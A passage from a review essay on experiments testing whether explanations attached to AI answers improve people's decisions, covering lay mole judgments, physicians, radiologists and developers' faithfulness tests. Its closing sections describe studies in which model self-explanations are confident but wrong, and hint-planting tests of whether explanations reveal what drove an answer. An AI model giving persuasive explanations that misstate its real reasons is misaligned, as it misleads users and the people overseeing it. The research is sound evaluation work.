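*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes the opposite view, that people who accept everything from an accurate system are merely complying, not relying on it appropriately. The distinction matters even to someone who only wants the right answer, because compliance offers no protection on questions where the assistant is weak, and an average accuracy figure doesn't show which questions those are. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow. Experienced photographers know when to override it, but a lay user who asks an assistant about an unusual mole may not know that this is a case where the assistant can fail.

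The case for deference also assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose the assistant that makes 10 errors in 1,000 is judging moles, and all 10 are melanomas that it calls harmless. Cautious users catch 5 of them, but also see a doctor about 50 moles that the assistant correctly called harmless. Their accuracy is 94.5%, against 99% for accepting everything. But catching 5 melanomas is worth 50 unnecessary appointments if missing a melanoma is more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary appointment. Guo and colleagues' approach can account for this difference because the researcher sets a payoff for each outcome. They note that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients, so there may be no single correct set of payoffs.

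Even if users do best by deferring to an assistant, persuasive explanations are a poor way to get them to defer, because they can raise acceptance of a bad assistant as easily as of a good one. The assistant's measured error rate would be a better guide to whether to defer.

The argument barely applies to preference-sensitive decisions. It compares the assistant's chance of being right with the user's, but a recommendation to remove a harmless mole is not right or wrong in itself. The patient could sensibly defer to an accurate assistant on how likely a scar is, but he knows better than the assistant how much the scar would bother him.

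## Experiments that add an explanation to an AI answer

For years before chatbots became common, researchers compared an AI's answer alone with the same answer plus an explanation. In most cases, a program calculated the explanation from a prediction model.

### Rules, highlights and mushrooms

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues asked 300 online workers to read short descriptions of people and predict either who had a high income or which defendants would reoffend within two years. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a rule explaining it. The rule listed a few details about the person that were enough on their own to determine the AI's prediction.

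In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right about 84% of the time on incomes and 69% on reoffending. Its predictions made people more accurate on incomes, but adding rules that explained the predictions did not significantly improve accuracy on either task. The rules also made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI, how well they told its right predictions from its wrong ones, or how confident they were. On incomes, people who saw both the predictions and the rules were more accurate than people without AI help. Without a group that saw only the predictions, the researchers could therefore have wrongly concluded that explanations improve decisions.

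Other early results were mixed. Alufaisan and colleagues list two experiments in which explanations helped, one on judging the fat content of food from pictures and one on the fake hotel reviews described above. In experiments on loans, reoffending, house prices and incomes, explanations either made no difference or made people less accurate. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bansal and colleagues (2021) found explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations and did not improve the combined accuracy of people and AI. The explanations in Bansal's study included reasons that experts had written for questions from a law school admission test.

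According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that adding an explanation to an AI's prediction often did not improve people's decisions. These explanations gave rules or showed which features of a case had counted most. The paper suggests that results may depend on the task, citing a 2024 experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues at a public art festival, where explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms.

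A chatbot's explanation is ordinary prose, which is easier for a lay user to read than a rule or a chart of features. That could make it more useful, more persuasive or both.

### More agreement with right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered every question, and half its answers were wrong. Participants saw some answers as a single sentence and others with a paragraph of reasons, links to three sources, or both. ChatGPT had written the reasons in advance. For wrong answers, the researchers had asked it why the answer was correct.

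| | Answer alone | With reasons | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discernment | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | 5.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Confidence when Theta was right, out of 7 | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong, out of 7 | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

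Discernment was negative in the first two columns because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. On those questions, the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible than the right one.

Adding reasons raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Kim and colleagues conclude that reasons increase reliance on both. The evidence is stronger for right answers, where they tested the effect directly. For wrong answers, they found only that the effect was not significantly different from the effect for right answers, which is weaker than showing that over-reliance rose. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers grew by about six points, which suggests that reasons helped users tell them apart, though this could be chance.

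Some of the effect may have come from people's suspicion of the single-sentence answers. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they went against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one said that the lack of one made the answer "too hard to trust". Few people are used to an assistant that answers in only one sentence. The experiment therefore measured a dislike of curt replies as well as the influence of explanations, and it's hard to see how any condition that gives only an answer could avoid this.

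Reasons also made participants less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, they wanted to ask one 65% of the time if it gave only its answer and 28% of the time if it also gave reasons. In a real conversation, some of those questions might have exposed the error.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made a prediction for each case and was right about 67% to 76% of the time. One group saw only the predictions. The others also saw reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. After each decision, people learned whether they had been right.

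Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected persuasive reasons to make people less accurate. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral reasons than with none. They took the longest to decide with extremely persuasive reasons. They also did not follow the AI significantly more often with these than with no reasons, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off.

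Agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right should raise accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. An equal rise in both would still have made people slightly more accurate, but an experiment with 40 people in each group for each task could easily miss such a small gain.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), studied what people think when they agree with an AI. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's estimate. Seeing these explanations was barely related to how often people switched from a wrong judgement to a right one (a correlation of 0.04) or from right to wrong (0.11).

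However, people who felt they understood how the AI worked switched more often in both directions. Matschak and colleagues think explanations increase this feeling, which then makes people trust the AI's competence and hold it responsible for the outcome. This is plausible, but they randomly assigned only the explanations, not the feeling of understanding, so people who were already inclined to trust the AI may simply have said they understood it.

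### When people can see the evidence

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, showing sources with the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, compared with showing the answer alone. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources that assistants cite.

Participants clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who did not click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

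Showing reasons as well as sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7 points. By the accuracy formula given earlier, adding reasons would make people more accurate overall only if the assistant was right more than 57% of the time.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained evidence against their own answers. In the Brazil example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted these three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions seem to have helped people reject wrong answers, but there were only three, and those answers may have been easier to doubt anyway.

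In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence much easier to reach. They asked 208 people to check eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, everyone saw an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two documents in the same window. Two of the three groups also saw an explanation of either the verdict or the AI's level of certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

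| | No reasons | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. Discernment was between 36 and 40 points in all three groups, far higher than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, although that experiment used unusually misleading questions.

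In the last row, people who were shown reasons read less of the evidence and decided about as well. The reasons saved them some work, a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." But Warren and colleagues had checked the explanations and edited them lightly. If an assistant summarized its sources badly, people who skipped the sources would have no way of noticing.

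### A test in which reasons helped people catch errors

The most favorable result for explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, which tests reasoning about written arguments. They chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly. One group saw only the model's answers. The other groups also saw ChatGPT's reasons, reasons written by experts, or the probability the model gave each option.

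| | Answer alone | ChatGPT's reasons | Experts' reasons | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |

Students who saw ChatGPT's reasons accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones (rejecting them and choosing the right option), so persuasion alone cannot explain the gain. These students were the only group that did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

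This result fits well with Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can check them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check the explanation against the text.

But students could check the experts' reasons, taken from Bansal and colleagues' study, in the same way, and those helped much less. This may be partly because students found ChatGPT's reasons clearer (they rated them 4.40 out of 5, against 3.70) and partly due to chance, since each group had only 20 students. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. The gain in accuracy is large, but it needs a bigger replication before anyone relies on it.

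The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In this experiment, 100 students did ten puzzles each. Those without help got 24.6% right, and those with any form of AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding reasons, a heat map or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. Students given written reasons corrected only 16% of the AI's errors. This was the lowest rate reported for any form of help, but the difference could also be due to chance.

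Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual puzzles, where people first have to translate the words back into shapes. They acknowledge that the two experiments also used different models and explanations, so they cannot tell which difference mattered.

### Whether reasons make people more confident

Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. For each visual puzzle, 27 students answered on their own, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either written reasons or a heat map. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

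| | On their own | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved the students' accuracy but did not make them more confident. Adding an explanation led to a small but statistically significant increase in confidence, with no further gain in accuracy.

Kim and colleagues found a larger rise in confidence. Adding reasons to Theta's answers raised participants' confidence by 0.71 points on a 7-point scale when the answers were right. When the answers were wrong, confidence still rose by 0.55 points, while participants' accuracy fell from 21.8% to 17.2%.

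In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people similarly trusted answers more when the explanations were longer. The experiment measured their confidence in the model's answers, not in their own decisions.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied the detail of an AI's replies, which is not quite the same as their length, by adding sources, facts and statistics. It also varied how confident the replies sounded. The 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions from 0% to 100% before and after reading a reply. Detailed replies with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident replies also made people's beliefs stronger or weaker, but led fewer people to change sides. Every participant saw some kind of reply, so the experiment can measure the effect of more detail but not the effect of adding reasons to a bare answer.

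However, neither Alufaisan and colleagues nor Warren and colleagues found a significant effect of explanations on confidence. The rating scale is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Kim and colleagues found a rise with a seven-point scale, which Warren and colleagues also used, and Cohen and colleagues found a rise with a five-point scale, which Alufaisan and colleagues also used.

The two experiments measured confidence in different things, which may have mattered more. Kim and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their answer to a factual question. In the fact-checking experiment, people rated their confidence in a decision to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Someone who doubts the AI can be very confident that more research is needed, so reasons that made the AI more convincing would not necessarily raise this rating.

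The best-supported explanation is that the two comparison groups had different amounts of information. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the answer alone had one sentence. Warren and colleagues' comparison group had a certainty score and two documents, which most of them read. Kim and colleagues' results show that extra information can change the effect of reasons. When people already had sources, adding reasons raised confidence by only 0.33 points for right answers and 0.18 for wrong ones, less than half the rise without sources. Reasons seem to raise confidence mainly when people have little else to rely on.

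Feedback could have had a similar effect in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, who told participants after every prediction whether they had been right. People who keep finding out that they were wrong are less likely to become overconfident. This is a guess, because the researchers did not vary the feedback.

Lukassen and colleagues' study of energy forecasts seems at first to be the clearest case of explanations raising confidence without improving accuracy. A program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and a language model explained each prediction in prose. In one test, the "users" estimated how far off the prediction was. Some saw no explanation, others the one for that week, and others a placebo, which was an explanation written for a different week.

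| | No explanation | Real explanation | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

But these users were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people, so the study did not directly measure human confidence, as Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge. The effect was also tiny, and the rise with the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance. In another test, adding an explanation to the underlying data did not significantly raise confidence.

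The study is more useful for its methods than for its results. A placebo can show whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence, as the randomly highlighted words did in the hotel review experiment. Lukassen and colleagues also fed the program distorted data. The models correctly flagged 30% of the resulting predictions as unreliable without explanations but only 15% with them, because the explanations made the odd predictions sound sensible. The same test would be worth running with people.

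### The results side by side

The table below covers only experiments with human participants. Arrows lead from the answer alone to the answer with an explanation.

| Experiment | Accuracy | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alufaisan and colleagues, incomes and reoffending | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
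| Matschak and colleagues, car prices | Not reported | No clear change | No clear change | Not reported |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 44.5% → 47.7% | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% | Up by about 0.6 out of 7 |
| *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, neutral reasons | No clear change | Up slightly | Up at least as much | Calibration unchanged |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | 48.5% → 72.5% | 63% → 89% | More errors corrected (28% → 48%) | Not reported |
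| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles in stages | 49.8% → 48.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 3.61 → 3.81 out of 5 |
| Warren and colleagues, reasons for the verdict | No clear change | 73% → 76% | 36% → 39% | No clear change |
| Steyvers and colleagues, exam and trivia questions | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Up, in the AI's answer |

Adding an explanation affected users' confidence slightly more consistently than any other outcome. Confidence rose in three of the five experiments that report its level and fell in none. Reliance on right answers showed the next most consistent change, rising clearly in two experiments and slightly in a third, with little or no change in the others.

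Reliance on wrong answers is less predictable. It seems to have risen in two experiments, but in the LSAT experiment people corrected more of the AI's errors. Accuracy improved substantially only in that experiment. It rose slightly in Kim and colleagues' experiment because people's greater agreement with right answers slightly outweighed their greater agreement with wrong ones.

These counts are only a rough guide. The experiments differ in size, and several of the null results are compatible with modest effects. There are also so few experiments that one good replication of the LSAT experiment could change the overall finding on accuracy.

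### What a stronger model would change

Most of the models in these experiments are much weaker than current ones, and the researchers made sure that they failed often. Matschak and colleagues had a car-price model that was right 98% of the time, so they altered the data it received until half the estimates shown to participants were wrong. Such high error rates let researchers observe many responses to errors, but they make overall accuracy a poor guide to what would happen with a good assistant.

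We can see how much the assistant's accuracy matters by varying it while keeping the acceptance rates from Kim and colleagues' experiment fixed.

| | Accuracy if the assistant is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 45% | 65% |
| With reasons | 48% | 75% |
| With sources | 53% | 71% |
| With both | 52% | 77% |

People decide best with sources alone when the assistant is bad, but they do better with reasons when it is good, because their most common mistake is then to reject a right answer. This is only an illustration. People would probably accept more answers from an assistant they knew to be reliable, and accepting all of them would make them right 95% of the time.

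A stronger model would make fewer errors, but its explanations for them might also be harder to fault. The contradiction about Brazil's population gave careful readers a chance to notice the mistake, and a better model would presumably contradict itself less often. None of these experiments tested whether a stronger model's errors are harder to notice.

For some tasks, a better model would make little difference. A student's family background and study habits do not determine whether the student will pass, so even an excellent model cannot reliably predict this. The researchers who ran the student experiment generated new predictions and explanations with more recent models and saw no reason to expect substantially different results.

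The participants also differed from people with a real problem, and using better models would not change that. Most were online workers paid a fixed fee to spend 15 to 30 minutes answering questions that did not affect them. They may have put in less effort than someone deciding about their own health or money. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and think aloud, they opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Being watched may have made them more careful, but having something at stake might have the same effect.

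Reasons do not always help, even when people are paid for right answers. Cohen and colleagues paid students for each right answer in all three of their experiments, but adding reasons to the AI's answers made only the students working on the LSAT more accurate.

Participants in these experiments read a fixed explanation and could not reply to it. A user who doubts an assistant's reasons can ask where a figure came from or what would change the answer. The assistant might then reveal an error or defend it more persuasively. A stronger model would probably be better at both.

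## How lay people, physicians and developers use explanations differently

Most participants in those experiments knew little that would help them check an AI's reasons. A physician knows far more about diagnosis, so the same explanation might mislead a patient but help a physician. Xu and colleagues examined this possibility in the skin study whose explanations appeared earlier, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The participants were 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students.

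### Lay people judging moles

The lay participants first read about the warning signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border and several colours, and did two practice questions. They then judged 12 photographs each, half of light skin and half of dark skin. The researchers picked the photographs so that their image classifier was right about ten in each person's set and wrong about two (83.3% accuracy). Some people saw only the classifier's answer and its confidence score. Others also saw a heat map, three similar images or a few written reasons from GPT-4V. Everyone judged each photograph once with AI help and once without it.

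The AI's help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% and narrowed the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin from 3.3 points to 1.7. But nearly all the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points because people mistook fewer of them for cancer. On melanomas, accuracy rose by half a point, which could easily be chance.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with each kind of help.

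| | Answer alone | Heat map | Similar images | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |

There were only two possible diagnoses, so these changes also measure reliance. Compared with the answer alone, written reasons made people 4.8 points more likely to accept a right answer and 6.5 points more likely to accept a wrong one. Discernment, the gap between accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones, therefore fell by 1.7 points, too little to mean much. The reasons seem to have made people accept the AI's answers more often without helping them tell which were right.

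All four kinds of help lowered people's accuracy more when the AI was wrong than they raised it when the AI was right. This is partly because people already answered correctly about 70% of the time, so they had more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Whether the written reasons help overall depends on how often the AI is right. By the accuracy formula given earlier, the extra gain and the extra loss cancel out when

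p × 4.8 = (1 − p) × 6.5

which gives p = 57.5%. At the classifier's actual accuracy of 83.3%, the reasons add 4.0 points and cost 1.1, for a net gain of 2.9. With an AI that was right half the time, people would lose almost a point. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT that lay people did better because they relied more on the models, and that the team was "just able to train very good AI models" for this task.

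The 57.5% figure is only a rough guide. After statistical adjustment, the extra gain could plausibly range from −2.4 to 12.6 points and the extra loss from −1.3 to 13.7. If the true gain were 2 points and the true loss 12, for example, the reasons would do harm unless the AI was right more than 86% of the time. The calculation also assumes that people would trust a worse AI just as much, and it treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm.

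We also don't know whether the assistants people use are accurate enough. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 two images each of 200 biopsied skin lesions. Each model gave the right diagnosis for about 42% of them. An image classifier from 2015, fine-tuned for about twenty minutes, was right for 62%. We can't compare these figures directly with the break-even point, because the models chose among six diagnoses instead of two, and every lesion had worried a clinician enough to biopsy it. But a specialized classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to a general assistant's.

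### What happened to confidence

Written reasons added almost nothing to people's average confidence, which rose by 1.9 points out of 100 when the answer came with reasons and by 1.8 when it came alone.

Average confidence can hide a problem. It showed no effect from written reasons, but when the AI was wrong, people's confidence matched their accuracy less well with written reasons than with the other kinds of help. MIT describes this as people being more confident about their wrong answers.

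The quality of the written reasons made less difference than it should have. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, poorly rated reasons still improved lay people's accuracy by 9 to 11 points more than poorly rated heat maps or similar images did. When the AI was wrong, well-rated reasons reduced accuracy by 12 points more than well-rated heat maps did. The dermatologists could still give reasons for a wrong diagnosis a good rating if the features described were real. These comparisons involve small subgroups, so the exact differences are unreliable.

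Xu and colleagues may have made matters worse by telling GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of and to add nothing else. They acknowledge that these instructions may have made its answers sound more confident. An ordinary assistant would probably have added a warning or suggested seeing a doctor.

### Which of these results are firm

The overall differences between the four kinds of help were not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that written reasons made lay people more accurate than the answer alone. Written reasons did significantly widen the gap between how well people did when the AI was right and when it was wrong, as we would expect if the reasons made people more deferential. Neither the extra gain with right answers nor the extra loss with wrong ones was significant by itself.

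Xu and colleagues also looked at "deferential" participants, whose final answers were wrong for both photographs that the AI got wrong. Without help, these participants had been right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but someone who misjudged both photographs without being influenced by the AI would also count as deferential, and would tend to have a lower unaided score. Two photographs are too few to distinguish such people from those the AI misled.

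Some participants decided before they saw the AI's answer, and others saw it along with the photograph. Final accuracy was about the same either way, for both lay people and physicians. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared with the photograph, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase in that share was 19 points, which occurred with written reasons.

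The 2025 preprint nevertheless stated in its abstract that showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, and later called the results "clear evidence" for letting clinicians decide first. The published article's abstract, which appears in Stanford University's *All Publications*, is more cautious and says that showing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stick with the first answer one sees. Both versions report the same numbers of lay people and physicians, and both conclude that written reasons helped lay people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the published study from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, gives changes of about 13% and 21%, which match the preprint, and describes the effect of order more firmly than the published abstract does.

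### Physicians with the same kinds of explanation

Physicians had a much harder task. They had to name the disease in a photograph in their own words, with up to three guesses. The AI could choose from 34 conditions. The accuracy figures below count only the first guess.

| | Lay people | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.7% | 11.5% |
| Accuracy with AI | 75.8% | 33.0% |
| How often the AI was right | 83% | About 79% |
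| Change with the answer alone | +4.8 points | +25.8 points |
| Change with written reasons | +7.7 points | +17.7 points |
| Change when the AI was wrong | −14.6 to −21.1 points | About 2 points at most |

The physicians gained most from the answer alone and least from written reasons, the reverse of the lay results. The 8-point difference was not statistically significant, although MIT reports it as a finding. Also unlike the lay users, the physicians were hardly less accurate when the AI's answer was wrong (last row), which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that physicians resist bad advice.

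But the physicians' accuracy had very little room to fall. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis is still wrong, so the switch doesn't change measured accuracy. If the physicians were right about 11.5% of the photographs that the AI got wrong, their accuracy on those photographs could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, even if they had accepted every wrong answer. Counting how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would better test whether they resisted it.

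The medical students provide a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. This supports the idea that expertise protects people against deference, though physicians may also have got more of these cases right because they knew more dermatology.

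Written reasons also affected physicians' confidence differently, raising it by 3.5 points and bringing it closer to their accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. Orson Xu, the lead researcher, told MIT that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. His account is sensible, but the experiment did not test how either group read the explanations.

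### Physicians who followed wrong advice

Other recent experiments also cast doubt on whether expertise is a reliable defence. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

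| | Brief answer | List of five diagnoses, with reasons | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

For the list, the table counts only the diagnosis at the top. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

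Radiologists did best when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning, scoring 7.2 points higher than with the brief answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. But radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as with the brief answer, so that claim has little support. Some of the advantage must have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step.

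The researchers tried to allow for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, but it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this restriction excluded the cases where the advice made the largest difference.

The list of five is more worrying, because experienced specialists who saw it followed most of the wrong diagnoses that GPT-4 ranked first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing a list of options makes people less likely to think of others. The comparison is based on few errors, since GPT-4 was wrong about seven of the 20 cases with the list and only four with step-by-step reasoning. Some errors may also have been harder to spot than others. The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful,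 so their opinions would not have revealed the problem.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied explanations in the form of cited sources. They gave each of 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

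In 48 decisions, the physician's own answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians who thought no passage supported the AI kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one passage supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Overall, they abandoned about 35% of these right answers. If the lay people in the skin study were right about 70% of the photographs that the AI got wrong, a fall of 21 points means they lost about 30% of their right answers. The tasks are too different for a proper comparison, but the physicians don't seem much less likely to abandon a right answer.

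The citations may not have caused all of this. Physicians judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the citations experimentally or include a group without them, and that the numbers are small.

Explanations can also help specialists a little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's answers and 82.7% when they also had explanations. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved and 20 got worse. In an earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system.

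Expertise probably protects physicians best when an explanation conflicts with something they know. It may protect them much less when the explanation looks like evidence they normally trust, such as a passage from a guideline.

### What developers want from an explanation

The man with the darkened mole wants to know what to do about it, while a developer wants to know how the model will behave with thousands of other photographs, what is wrong with the model and how to fix it. Researchers usually test explanations for developers' purposes by checking whether people can use them to predict the model's behaviour or find a fault in it, and whether the explanations accurately reflect how the model works.

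*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's answer and its explanation, and predict how the answer would change if the input were different. For instance, if the explanation for a melanoma classification cites the mole's border, a reader might predict that the model would classify the mole as harmless if the border were smooth.

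*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used this test on data that included heart disease records. One model gave an answer about a patient and explained it, and a second model used the explanation to predict the first model's answer about a related case. Explanations improved these predictions for every model tested. The models' explanations of their own answers also seemed to contain information that an outside observer lacked.

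*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reported less encouraging results for mistakes and unusual behaviour in response to open-ended prompts. Other models predicted the behaviour of two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, no better with the Qwen models' explanations than from the conversation alone. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. In the skin study, by contrast, the people with the least knowledge seemed to be harmed most. But in both studies, a misleading explanation could reduce performance further among those who did well without help.

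In these two studies, other language models made the predictions. Models are cheaper than human participants, but they may work out the answer without using the explanation. The subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) refers to this problem. Researchers therefore need to compare predictions with and without the explanation, just as tests with lay users need an answer-alone condition. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes this comparison with both people and models.

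Suppose a developer deliberately trains a mole classifier on photographs in which most melanomas have a ruler beside them and most harmless moles do not, so the classifier learns to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. The developer then gives the classifier's explanations to colleagues who don't know about the rulers and counts how many discover the fault. This is a clear test because the developer knows exactly what the colleagues should find.

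A tester can plant a hint in a question to a language model, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a good explanation should mention the hint. In *Would this change your answer?*, the trained models did poorly on a test with hints.

A developer may also want to know whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes this from whether readers find the explanation plausible and whether it helps them achieve their goals. One way to test faithfulness is to change whatever the explanation identifies as important. In Sun's fact-checking example, an explanation might identify "Rodney", "California" and "USA" as the words that matter most to the verdict. If a tester removed them and the verdict stayed the same, the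 tester would have reason to doubt that it depended on them. But nobody has a definitive record of a model's reasons to compare with its explanation, so Sun also examines whether existing tests of faithfulness are reliable.

Researchers disagree about how these tests relate to one another. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses prediction to measure faithfulness, while *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* treats it as a measure of usefulness. An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without accurately describing how the model reaches them. For example, the explanation "I call moles with uneven borders melanoma" might help people predict a classifier's answers even if the classifier responds instead to a colour that usually accompanies uneven borders.

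### An explanation can suit one reader and fail another

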